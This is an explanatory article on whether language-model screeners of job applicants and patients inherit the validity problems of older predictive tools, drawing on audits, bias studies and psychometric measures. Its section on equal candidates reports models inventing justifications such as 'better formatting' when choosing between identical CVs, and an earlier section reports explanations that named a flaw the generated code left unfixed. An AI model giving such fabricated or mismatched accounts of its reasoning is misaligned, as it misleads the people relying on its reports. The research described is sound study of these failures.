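# Do language-model agents that make decisions about people inherit the validity problems of older predictive tools?

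## Predictive tools, language-model agents and the meaning of validity

Employers, hospitals, courts and welfare agencies have long used statistical models to score people. A predictive tool is a statistical or machine-learning model that is trained on past cases to predict an outcome for a person and then used to decide, for example, whether to interview, insure, investigate or release them. In recent years, large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text to respond to instructions in words, have taken over part of this work. An LLM agent is an LLM set up to read records, ask questions or use software, and then to score, rank, route or recommend people. Critics of predictive tools argue that many of their scores lack validity, meaning roughly that the scores do not measure or predict what their users think they do. LLM agents produce scores differently, so how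 much of this criticism applies to them is an open question.

### One applicant scored twice

A hypothetical applicant for a job as an insurance claims handler is assessed by both a predictive tool and a language-model agent. The predictive tool is real and belonged to pymetrics, a hiring-software company. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

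The employer sends the applicant to the pymetrics website, where she plays 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. The software turns her play into numerical features. Pymetrics has already trained a classifier for this employer and this role, using the gameplay of at least 50 current job-holders as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative examples. The classifier learned which patterns of play distinguish the job-holders from other people. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to use as examples.

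The classifier gives the applicant a score between 0 and 1. The employer sees "recommend" if the score is above 0.5 and "do not recommend" if it is below, although some employers prefer a scale with more steps. On average, a position drew 2,404 applications, and 41.8% of applications fell in the lower group. With that many applications, a hiring manager is unlikely to look again at anyone in that group. The same model always gives identical features the same score. If the applicant applies to another pymetrics client within 330 days, pymetrics feeds her stored features into that client's model.

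In the LLM pipeline, a recruiter gives a general-purpose model the job description, the applicant's CV and a prompt, which might ask for a rating out of ten with reasons, or for the stronger of two candidates. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested models on the two-candidate choice in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They hypothesise that many smaller companies and government agencies use models in this way, straight "out of the box". The applicant plays no games, and there is no sample of 50 employees to show the model which claims handlers did well at this firm. The model's standard for a good claims handler comes from the prompt, the job description and its general training. It returns a rating, a ranking or a choice, usually with a fluent written rationale, which a recruiter reads or other software uses to fill a shortlist.

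*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment systems, uses "agent" in a strict sense, for a system that keeps track of a case, consults tools and adapts its next step to what it finds. Such a system might search the web for a project that an applicant mentions, or ask her about a gap in her employment. Many systems that their makers call agents don't meet this definition because they run a fixed sequence of modules. The looser meaning of "LLM agent" covers both kinds of system, which is useful here because most of the available evidence concerns models that read a document and answer once.

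The two pipelines differ most in what each was fitted to. Measurement researchers call the quality a decision-maker cares about the construct, which here is the ability to handle claims. They call the recorded outcome that stands in for it the target. The pymetrics target was membership of a group of job-holders whom the employer had picked. This is a rather indirect stand-in, since people hold jobs for many reasons besides doing them well, but it is explicit, so an outsider can name it and object to it. The LLM usually has no target for this job. Its user does not have to find 50 suitable employees, but has no record of outcomes to check the ratings against unless someone collects one.

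### The case against predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) is the most systematic critique of the older tools. It uses "predictive optimization" to mean systems that use machine learning, predict future outcomes, and make decisions about individuals based on those predictions.

They illustrate what the definition covers with four ways of running college admissions. A hand-written rule, such as a minimum test score plus one extracurricular activity, involves no machine learning. A model trained on admissions officers' past decisions copies their judgments instead of forecasting an outcome. A model that ranks whole high schools by how well their students later do at college makes no decisions about individuals. The only example of predictive optimization is a model that predicts each applicant's grades at the end of the first year so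 that the college can admit those with the highest predictions.

Its appeal is easy to see. Human judges are inconsistent, costly and sometimes prejudiced, and bureaucratic rules are crude. A model with a clear target seems to replace both with an objective standard. To find out how such systems fare, Wang and colleagues went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 potential applications, and chose eight for close study because the decisions mattered a great deal, the tools were widespread and still in use, and enough documentation existed. For each of the eight, Wang and colleagues name the construct and the target:

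| Tool | Construct | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Pretrial risk | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release or bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining the firm | Whether to interview or hire |
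| EAB Navigate | Dropping out of college | Varies, e.g. graduation within four years | Which students to help |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | An assessment that someone is at high risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Who enters a high-risk care programme |
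| Velogica | Life-insurance risk | Death or policy lapse | Whether to insure, and at what rate |

Against these tools they bring seven objections, which follow the steps of building and using a model:

1. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, because a forecast of who will do badly does not show whom an intervention would help, and the decision can itself change the outcome.
2. The target differs from the construct, as healthcare costs differ from the need for care.
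3. The people on whom developers train a tool differ from the people on whom others use it, a difference known as distribution shift.
4. Nobody can predict social outcomes for individuals very accurately, with or without machine learning.
5. Adjusting the algorithm cannot remove all differences in performance between groups: where the outcome is commoner in one group than in another, a score that means the same risk for both must produce different rates of false alarms.
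6. People need explanations and a route of appeal in order to contest a decision, and providing these uses up the savings that made the tool attractive.
7. People change their behaviour to get a better score, and the score then loses its meaning (Goodhart's law).

Wang and colleagues checked eight tools against seven objections and found concrete or partial evidence for the objection in all 56 combinations. Partial evidence can mean that someone had studied a closely related tool, or that Wang and colleagues supplied the analysis themselves, often because the developer had published so little. They also picked prominent tools rather than drawing a sample. Their review provides strong evidence that these weaknesses recur wherever people build such systems, but weaker evidence of how much damage each weakness does in a particular tool.

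They conclude that predictive optimization should be presumed illegitimate until the developer has answered each objection, and they supply 27 questions for this purpose. They allow exceptions where little is at stake, such as a travel agency predicting who may want a holiday.

### How much of the definition an LLM screener meets

An LLM that screens CVs uses machine learning and contributes to decisions about individuals, but it is doubtful whether it meets the remaining condition, predicting a future outcome. A prompt that asks which of two candidates is better qualified asks for a judgment about the present. The recruiter no doubt hopes that the better-qualified person will do the job better, but the prompt doesn't ask for that forecast, and nobody has tuned the model to get it right. Even a prompt that asks how likely the applicant is to stay for a year only makes the system look like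 a predictive tool, because the model was not trained on records of who left this employer.

Such a screener is closer to what Wang and colleagues call automating judgment, as when software learns to grade essays from human graders' marks. The fit is imperfect, because the essay software copies identifiable people doing the same task, whereas a general-purpose LLM has learned its standards from text and feedback on many other matters. If the prompt lists firm requirements, such as a licence and five years' experience, the screener also resembles the automation of an existing rule. Wang and colleagues say that automated judgment has every limitation of human judgment except inconsistency. An LLM may be inconsistent too, because it can answer the same question differently on different occasions.

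Their argument therefore does not apply to language-model agents by definition alone. They present predictive optimization as an ideal type and say that their analysis applies more strongly the more closely a system resembles it, so each objection has to be checked separately.

Some uses of LLMs do meet the definition. An organisation can train a language model further on recorded outcomes, which makes it a predictive tool that reads text. It can also ask an LLM to write the code for a conventional predictive model. Zhang and Coston (2026) examined this second use in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, with 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They focused on decision dependency, in which past decisions affect the recorded outcomes. Suppose a child-welfare office wants to predict a child's risk if it takes no action. Its records include many children whose families it investigated and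 helped, and some of them did well because it stepped in. A model trained on all the records will score similar children as low-risk, and the office may then turn away cases in which help works. One remedy is to train only on cases in which the office did not step in, provided that the recorded features capture whatever influenced both the decision and the outcome.

When given a description of the data and no hint about the trap, the first six models that Zhang and Coston tested never avoided it in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks, and avoided it in 20% of their answers in an employment task. Five newer models avoided it more often, in 23% of child-welfare answers, 2% of healthcare answers and 78% of employment answers. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare answers, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not address it. Prompts that spelled out the target, the assumption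 and the procedure raised the share of suitable code to 99–100%, and for the newer models a plain description of how the decision affects the outcome was nearly always enough. The models could evidently write the right procedure but did not reliably do so without such prompting, so an analyst who overlooks the trap will often get code that falls into it.

The claim that LLM agents inherit a problem is a claim about its cause. Some causes remain, since applicants still write their own CVs and want the job, whatever reads the CV. Others move to a different step, as when a stand-in for job ability is chosen in the wording of a prompt instead of in the training data. A cause may also be weaker than before. A model that was not fitted to 50 employees of one firm is less likely to favour people who happen to play games as those employees do. Similar failure rates do not show that a problem is inherited,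 because an LLM may make a familiar error for a new reason, which would require a different remedy.

### Kinds of validity

The vocabulary comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. For the claims handler, the question is whether her score reflects her ability to handle claims or something else, such as a polished writing style. Criterion validity is the degree to which the score agrees with an outcome or standard that matters, such as how accurately she settles claims in her first year. Discriminant validity is the degree to which the score is unaffected by irrelevant things, such as her name or hobbies.

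Reliability is the degree to which the same person gets the same score when nothing relevant has changed. It limits how valid a tool can be, because a score that varies at random cannot agree closely with anything. But a reliable tool can still be invalid. A tool that ranked claims handlers by height, for example, would be extremely reliable, but it would not measure how well they do their jobs.

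Authors sometimes use these words differently, and the differences affect what their results can support. Zhang and Coston call a model valid if it estimates the intended target, which is a question about the design of the analysis. Castleman and colleagues use "criterion validity" more narrowly than usual. They split a job description into required and preferred qualifications, generate a CV that meets exactly the requirements, and then have an LLM remove some required qualifications or add some preferred ones. They measure the share of such pairs in which the model under test picks the CV with more of the listed qualifications. For discriminant validity, they use pairs with the same qualifications but different signals of race or gender, and count how often the model declines to choose.

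An advantage of the design is that the right answer is known and does not depend on the opinions of recruiters, who may be wrong. A model that fails the test has failed at a basic task, but passing shows only that it can identify what the advertisement asks for. The test does not measure whether people with those qualifications do the job better, so Castleman and colleagues call good performance necessary but not sufficient.

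### Measures of accuracy

Most studies use one of a few statistics to measure how well scores agree with outcomes, and the same scores can look good on one statistic and poor on another. Suppose an employer hires ten people regardless of their scores and finds after a year that four of them do the job well. The base rate, the share of the group for whom the outcome occurs, is 40%.

| Score | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
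|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did well? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

With a cut at 0.5, the tool recommends five people, of whom three did well. Precision, the share of recommended people who did well, is 3/5, or 0.60. Recall, the share of good workers whom the tool recommended, is 3/4, or 0.75. Moving the cut usually raises one and lowers the other, so researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two. Here F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67.

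AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't require a cutoff score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good worker has a higher score than a randomly chosen poor one. Four good and six poor workers make 24 good-poor pairs, and the good worker has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUC is 20/24, or 0.83. Coin-flipping would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

R² compares the tool's squared error with the error from predicting the average for everyone. If "did well" counts as 1 and "did not" as 0, the squared differences between the ten people's outcomes and their scores add up to 1.725. Giving everyone the base rate of 0.4 produces a total of 2.4. R² is therefore 1 − 1.725/2.4, or 0.28, which means the scores reduce the squared error by a little over a quarter. That sounds less impressive than the AUC of 0.83, though both describe the same ten people.

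None of these statistics has an agreed pass mark. Wang and colleagues report AUCs of 0.68 to 0.81 for HireVue's models, and object that no evidence was given for the accompanying claim that anything above 0.60 distinguishes the two classes "fairly well". All the measures also compare scores with the target, so a high value doesn't show that the target is a good one. Unlike the employer in the example, real employers seldom hire people their tool rejects, so they rarely learn how those people would have done.

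### Where these systems are in use

Published figures for the use of AI in hiring range from about a quarter of organisations to nine tenths of employers. Bommasani and colleagues say that over 90% of US employers rely on hiring algorithms of any kind. Castleman and colleagues repeat roughly the same number with the word "allegedly", and add that business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to find.

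SHRM, the American association for human-resources professionals, found lower adoption when it surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents, 39% said that their organisation's HR function had adopted AI, and 27% reported its use in recruiting. These percentages are approximate, because SHRM did not weight the answers and gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another. A later summary by SHRM (2026) lists résumé screening among the common uses. In the survey, 56% of respondents said that they do not formally measure whether their AI investments succeed, which suggests that few employers could say whether their screening is valid. As a further check on the higher figures, The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports Eurostat data showing that only 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees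 used AI for any purpose in 2025.

Companies that sell services to job-seekers publish much larger numbers. Resume Genius (2026) polled 1,500 US hiring managers and reports that 87% use AI somewhere in recruitment and 58% use it to screen résumés. The polls differ widely on how much AI decides without human review, which matters most to applicants. In the poll behind WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), 65% of hiring managers said that AI automatically rejects applicants before a human has looked at them. In the poll reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, only 6% said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Differences in wording may explain some of this gap, but it is too large for either number to be relied on. The headline figures also count language models and older software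 together.

Employers still involve people in hiring decisions. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reports that more than half of the employers surveyed by Greenhouse, a recruiting-software company, have added an extra human interview, partly because they struggle to tell real applicants from fake or AI-generated ones. Zhao and Wei coded 40 representative works on recruitment AI and found none that establishes that it is safe to leave the final employment decision to the system.

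The largest announced programme in medicine is in England. In *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*, published in July 2026, NHS England promises an AI triage tool in the NHS App for more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and for all users by April 2028. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's replies, then either directs the patient to a service or passes information to clinicians, who set the priority. NHS England does not state whether the tool uses a language model. The only reported result is a 29% fall in the number of people queuing on the phone at one practice in Sussex, and nobody had independently published that figure when The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* appeared. A shorter phone queue is not evidence that the tool sends patients to the right place.

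Another product, Smart Triage, already serves more than 200 general practices and practice networks with about three million patients, according to Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*. Its supplier credits it with ending the morning rush for appointments, but it is again unclear from the published description whether a language model does the sorting. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, the protocol for an independent evaluation of such tools, Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) describe systems that combine machine learning with fixed clinical rules and leave the final decision subject to human review. They judge the evidence on AI triage at first contact with the health service to be limited, with most studies coming from hospitals, and expect to complete their evaluation by the end of January 2027.

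## Whether the score measures the quality it is meant to measure

Developers of predictive tools have to use a recorded target as a substitute for the quality they want to measure, because records rarely contain that quality. When the two differ, a tool can predict the target very well and still rank people wrongly. A language model doesn't need a recorded target, which might remove the problem or might move it somewhere harder to see.

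### Healthcare costs and medical need

The best-known mismatch comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial tool used to pick patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and primary-care appointments. Wang and colleagues identify the tool as Optum's ImpactPro. Health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

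Outside researchers seldom see how a commercial tool works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had one tool's inputs, scores and target. They also had the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The tool uses a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the current year. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

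Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, which is what the tool was built to predict. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and at the 97th percentile they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

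Both findings can be true because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting likely reasons, including transport, competing demands from jobs and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Whatever the causes, a tool that predicts costs accurately will understate how ill Black patients are.

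To measure the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation in which they swapped healthier white patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the target:

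| Target | Share of all costs in the top-scoring 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top-scoring 3% | Black patients in the top-scoring 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A buyer comparing the models' predictive performance would see fairly small differences, but the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group.

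Optum called the conclusions "misleading", saying that health systems use much more than predicted cost to select patients, Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. Doctors at the hospital had discretion, but it made little difference. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among those with similar scores. Optum also repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and found the same bias. A new target that combined health with cost, which Optum worked on with Obermeyer and colleagues, reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

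The number of chronic conditions is also a stand-in for need. People who rarely see a doctor collect fewer diagnoses, so the count probably understates illness among those with poor access to care. The study shows that cost was a much worse target than the count, without establishing that the count measures need.

### Why accuracy on a target proves so little

Suppose a score correlates 0.6 with a target, and the target correlates 0.5 with the construct. It is natural to assume that the score must then have at least a modest positive correlation with the construct, but the arithmetic allows almost anything. The correlation between score and construct must lie within

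0.6 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0.30 ± 0.69,

which runs from about −0.39 to 0.99.

Both ends of the range can occur. Suppose an insurer uses managers' ratings as its target, and the ratings depend partly on how well employees handle claims (ability) and partly on how much they are seen in the office (visibility). If ability and visibility are unrelated and all measures are standardised, the rating might be 0.5 × ability + 0.87 × visibility. One tool produces a score equal to 0.99 × ability + 0.12 × visibility. Another produces −0.39 × ability + 0.92 × visibility. Both scores correlate 0.6 with the ratings, so the insurer will find them equally accurate when it checks them against the ratings. But the first score measures ability almost perfectly, while the second favours visible employees who are slightly worse at the job.

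Such extremes are unlikely in practice. If a score is related to ability only through the ratings, its correlation with ability is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. But nobody can tell from the accuracy figure where in the range a tool falls. Better prediction of the target narrows the range, but even with a correlation of 0.9 between score and target, it runs from 0.07 to 0.83. A score that predicted the ratings perfectly would have a correlation with ability of exactly 0.5, the same as the ratings themselves. The correlation between score and ability is certain to be positive only when the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1, and two correlations of 0.7 give only 0.98. In most real cases, nobody knows how well the target tracks the construct, since an employer who could measure the construct directly would have used it as the target.

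Measurement theorists therefore treat validity as a property of the conclusion people draw from a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as M ∧ A → I, which means that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. They apply the framework to benchmarks for machine-learning models, but they took it from psychological and educational testing, where it concerns people's scores. In this framework, the user of a score states the intended inference, lists the conditions under which it would hold, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

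Measurements show that the hospital tool's scores predict the costs of new patients. The intended inference is that the patients with the highest scores need the most care. This assumes, among other things, that patients who cost the same are equally ill, whatever their race. Obermeyer and colleagues tested that assumption and found it false. The scores still support a much narrower inference, that these patients will probably be expensive. Developers could not have found the mistake with a conventional accuracy test, in which they set some cases aside and see how well the model predicts them, because those cases also use cost as the target.

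### A construct put into words

An LLM could avoid this problem. The hospital could ask a model to read each patient's record and rate the complexity of the patient's health needs, defined as the number and severity of conditions that require active management. The prompt doesn't mention money, and nobody has fitted the model to the hospital's spending. An insurer could likewise describe good claims handling in a paragraph instead of relying on its managers' ratings. If the definition were poor, the insurer could rewrite it in an afternoon, and an applicant or regulator who saw the prompt could object to it in plain language.

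But a short definition leaves most of the standard unstated. It does not specify how many years of experience make up for a missing skill, or whether a low asking price is a good or bad sign. The model decides such matters using whatever it absorbed in training, and the person who wrote the prompt never sees those choices. Bias in the inputs also remains. A patient who seldom sees a doctor has a sparse record, so a model may underestimate the patient's needs even if it never considers cost.

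In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) measured one such unstated standard in Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model then in use on a large European marketplace for freelancers. From real profiles and project descriptions, they built 10,800 artificial profiles of software developers and 16 artificial projects, covering every combination of the attributes they varied. The model rated each developer's chance of being hired for each project on a ten-point scale, for 172,800 pairs in all. Because the attributes varied independently, they could estimate how many points each one was worth.

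Having too little experience lowered a developer's score by 2.25 points, the largest penalty. The second largest, 1.2 points, was for having no history on the platform, compared with 0.7 points for having substantially different technical skills from those requested. The model also marked developers down for charging less than the client had offered. Its explanations suggested that a low rate might indicate limited experience, even though the profile stated the developer's years of experience. A simple weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, so the model behaved much like an unwritten points system.

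Some clients might approve of these weights, since reputation matters to people who hire strangers online. The prompt also asked for a probability of hiring, so the score may reflect clients' habits as well as a developer's competence. Hoffmann and colleagues have not yet shown the same profiles to human recruiters, and they tested only one model, which is now old. Still, a client who asked only for a good match would hardly expect a newcomer with the right skills to score below an established freelancer with the wrong ones. The experiment also shows that outsiders can work out the model's hidden standard, using a method that would be far too expensive with human judges.

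### CVs with a known order

Before asking whether a model's unstated preferences are sensible, an employer might check whether it follows the stated ones. Castleman and colleagues built their test of CV screening for this purpose. They start by dividing everything that might appear on a CV into attributes that are relevant to a given job and attributes that are not. If R(A) is the set of relevant attributes that candidate A has, a valid screener must satisfy two axioms:

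1. Strict preference: if A has every relevant attribute that B has and at least one more, the screener prefers A. In symbols, R(A) ⊃ R(B) ⇒ A ≻ B.
2. Indifference: if A and B have the same relevant attributes, the screener treats them as equal, whatever else differs. In symbols, R(A) = R(B) ⇒ A ∼ B.

These axioms are hard to dispute because they do not specify how to weight different qualifications. They do not apply when one candidate has a licence and the other has more experience, so a screener can satisfy both axioms and still weight qualifications poorly.

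Castleman and colleagues took 186 advertisements for 25 job titles, mostly in technology companies, from the recruiting platform Greenhouse. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the CVs. Each unequal pair consisted of a base CV and a weaker or stronger version that differed by one, two or three qualifications. Equal pairs came from rewording a CV and attaching different names, awards or memberships. The test had 6,809 pairs. The tested models could answer "first", "second" or "abstain", and the prompt told them to abstain if the candidates were equally qualified. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the model chose the better CV, and discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it abstained.

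Neither score means much without the other. A model that flipped a coin and never abstained would get 0.5 on the first and 0 on the second, and one that always abstained would get 0 and 1.

The next table gives criterion validity by the number of qualifications that separated the two CVs. Each figure is the average of two results, one for CVs written by Claude and one for CVs written by Gemini. The models tended to do slightly better on the Gemini CVs. The last column gives the share of a model's errors in which it abstained instead of choosing the weaker candidate.

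| Model | One | Two | Three | Errors that were abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.900 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 0.865 | 0.955 | 0.985 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.850 | 0.950 | 0.980 | 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.785 | 0.930 | 0.970 | 84% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.780 | 0.950 | 0.975 | 88% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.695 | 0.885 | 0.930 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 | 0.755 | 0.770 | 35% |
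| GPT-4o mini | 0.545 | 0.820 | 0.915 | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.470 | 0.715 | 0.820 | 94% |

The best models were nearly always right when the candidates differed by three qualifications. Results were worse when they differed by only one, which is probably more common near the cut-off for a popular job, where many applicants look alike. Even then, the stronger models seldom chose the weaker candidate. If GPT-5's errors split between wrong choices and abstentions in the same proportion at every level of difficulty, it chose the weaker candidate in about one or two of every hundred pairs that differed by one qualification, and its other errors on those pairs were abstentions. The practical effect of an abstention depends on the employer, who can send the pair to a recruiter or set up the software so that it must pick someone.

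Some of the recorded errors may not be errors. In one pair, the added qualification was the candidate's claim of "technical curiosity and passion" for new internet technologies, and six of nine models treated the two candidates as equal. A sceptical recruiter might well do the same. In another pair, seven of eight models abstained although one candidate had a computer science degree and the other listed no education. But the advertised requirement was a degree "or equivalent practical experience", which the other candidate may have had. The axioms are sound, but applying them requires someone to decide what counts as having a qualification, and the models' standard was sometimes stricter or more lenient than the test's.

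Criterion validity was lower outside the original set of artificial software engineers' CVs. On average, it was 0.06 lower for nurse practitioners, with job advertisements taken from LinkedIn and Indeed, and 0.09 lower for real software engineers' CVs posted on Reddit, which Castleman and colleagues edited to create a known order. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.97 on the artificial software CVs, 0.93 on the nurses' CVs and 0.92 on the real software CVs. The corresponding scores were 0.94, 0.90 and 0.87 for GPT-5, and 0.72, 0.59 and 0.43 for Llama 3.3 70B. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only ten real CVs for each occupation, but messier documents will plausibly make the task harder.

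The test is necessary but not sufficient, chiefly because it defines a good candidate as one who matches the job advertisement. If an insurer's advertisement asks for a degree that has no bearing on claims handling, a model with perfect criterion validity will score graduates higher. Developers of older tools chose a stand-in for the quality they cared about when they picked a target to predict. Now whoever writes the advertisement makes that choice, usually without thinking of it as a measurement decision.

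All nine models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones would probably score higher, since the larger and more recent models did better in the test. Roy, Majumdar and Deb ran a comparable experiment in *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), with four LLMs, 210 CVs and 14 jobs in information technology, law, healthcare operations, medicine and education. Fifteen specialists reviewed the job descriptions and the intended order of the CVs, which partly addresses the doubt about what counts as a qualification. The models' numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than their pass-or-fail decisions did, so an employer who asks only for a yes or no may be losing information that a score would provide.

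### Equal candidates and irrelevant signals

Most of the models in Castleman and colleagues' test were worse at recognising a tie than at identifying the better candidate. When two software engineers were equally qualified, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained in 99% of cases and GPT-5 in 98%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash abstained in only 75%, Gemma 3 12B in 37% and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%. Gemma's good results on unequal pairs are less impressive given that it tended to choose someone whether or not there was a reason. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 96% of equal pairs, but also on many unequal ones. When models chose between equal candidates, they sometimes made up a reason, such as "better formatting" when the two CVs were formatted much the same way.

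The arbitrary choices favored some groups more than others. When an award or membership indicated race and gender, models wrongly preferred white men in 14% of the equal pairs in which they appeared, white women in 22%, Black men in 24% and Black women in 25%. When only a name indicated race and gender, the rates were all between 10% and 12%. When Castleman and colleagues removed the option to abstain, models selected white men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate model on unequal pairs, showed a clear difference.

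Castleman and colleagues suspect that developers have over-corrected for the opposite bias in earlier models, so much that demographic signals may override qualifications. But their results suggest that the signals mostly worked as tie-breakers, because when one candidate was better qualified, models overrated candidates from the different groups at similar rates. The awards are also imperfect demographic signals. Associations for Black professionals are common in the United States, but the "European Men's Professional Association" that appeared on some white men's CVs would seem odd to most American recruiters, and models may have been reacting partly to that oddness.

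Earlier audits of LLM screeners mostly varied only the applicant's name, a method economists had developed to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises the main experiments. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious applicants in Boston and Chicago with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical applicants with typically Black names. A much larger experiment, published in 2022, sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large firms and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within employers. Among the first audits of language models, one from 2023 detected no bias by race or gender, but several from 2024, which Roy and colleagues review, found racial and gender disparities in how GPT models and search-based screeners ranked CVs.

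Gao and colleagues applied the design of the 2022 experiment to 14 models released from May 2023 to April 2026. Each model played a hiring manager and answered yes or no to 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a name suggesting a Black or white candidate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points and male names by 1.9. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white or male names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and most of the 13 favoured women. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across generations, but the older generation consists of a single model.

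These averages understate how often the name changed whether a candidate would get a phone call, because decisions in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the two candidates in a pair different answers in 5.8% of pairs, and the later models did so in about 2% to 15%.

Other recent audits differ on the size of the remaining bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that, in a Japanese setting, five models scored candidates with female names 0.16 points higher on average than identical candidates with male names. The effect was clear for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not statistically significant for Llama 3.3 70B. Roy and colleagues found little or no name bias in any of the four models they tested, including with Indian surnames associated with protected castes. Hoffmann and colleagues found almost no average effect of female or Arabic names on Gemini's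 scores, but the model weighted criteria slightly differently across groups. For example, it penalised women more than men for charging below the client's rate, and penalised men with Arabic names more for a weak reputation on the platform.

A tool trained on an employer's past decisions tends to repeat whatever prejudice shaped them. The name audits suggest that LLMs are less predictable, with biases that can run in either direction and that developers can change, deliberately or not, between releases. These audits cover only part of validity, because a screener that picked applicants by lottery would show no name gap even though its picks would be unrelated to how well applicants could do the job.

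### A direct comparison with trained models

Unlike these tests, *A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches* (Couvillion, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at Auburn University, compares an LLM with the kind of tool it would replace. Both were used to score workplace competencies, the broad skills that employers usually assess through structured interviews. Couvillion trained predictive models on data from 636 full-time employees recruited online, then used the models and an LLM to score 103 other employees, who were taking part-time MBA classes in China. She prompted the LLM in four ways, with and without worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

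A teamwork score has high convergent validity if it agrees with a separate measure of teamwork, and high discriminant validity if it agrees much less with measures of other competencies. Older automated tools often have poor discriminant validity. *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments* reports average convergent and discriminant correlations of 0.66 and 0.58, the second of which should be much lower. With averages this close, an employer can't be sure that scores for different competencies reflect much more than one general impression.

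Couvillion found that both methods had good measurement properties and that the LLM did better on convergent and discriminant validity. Its scores also had higher incremental criterion-related validity, meaning they improved the prediction of an outcome more when added to other information. This is the most direct evidence that a written description of a construct can be a better guide than a model fitted to examples.

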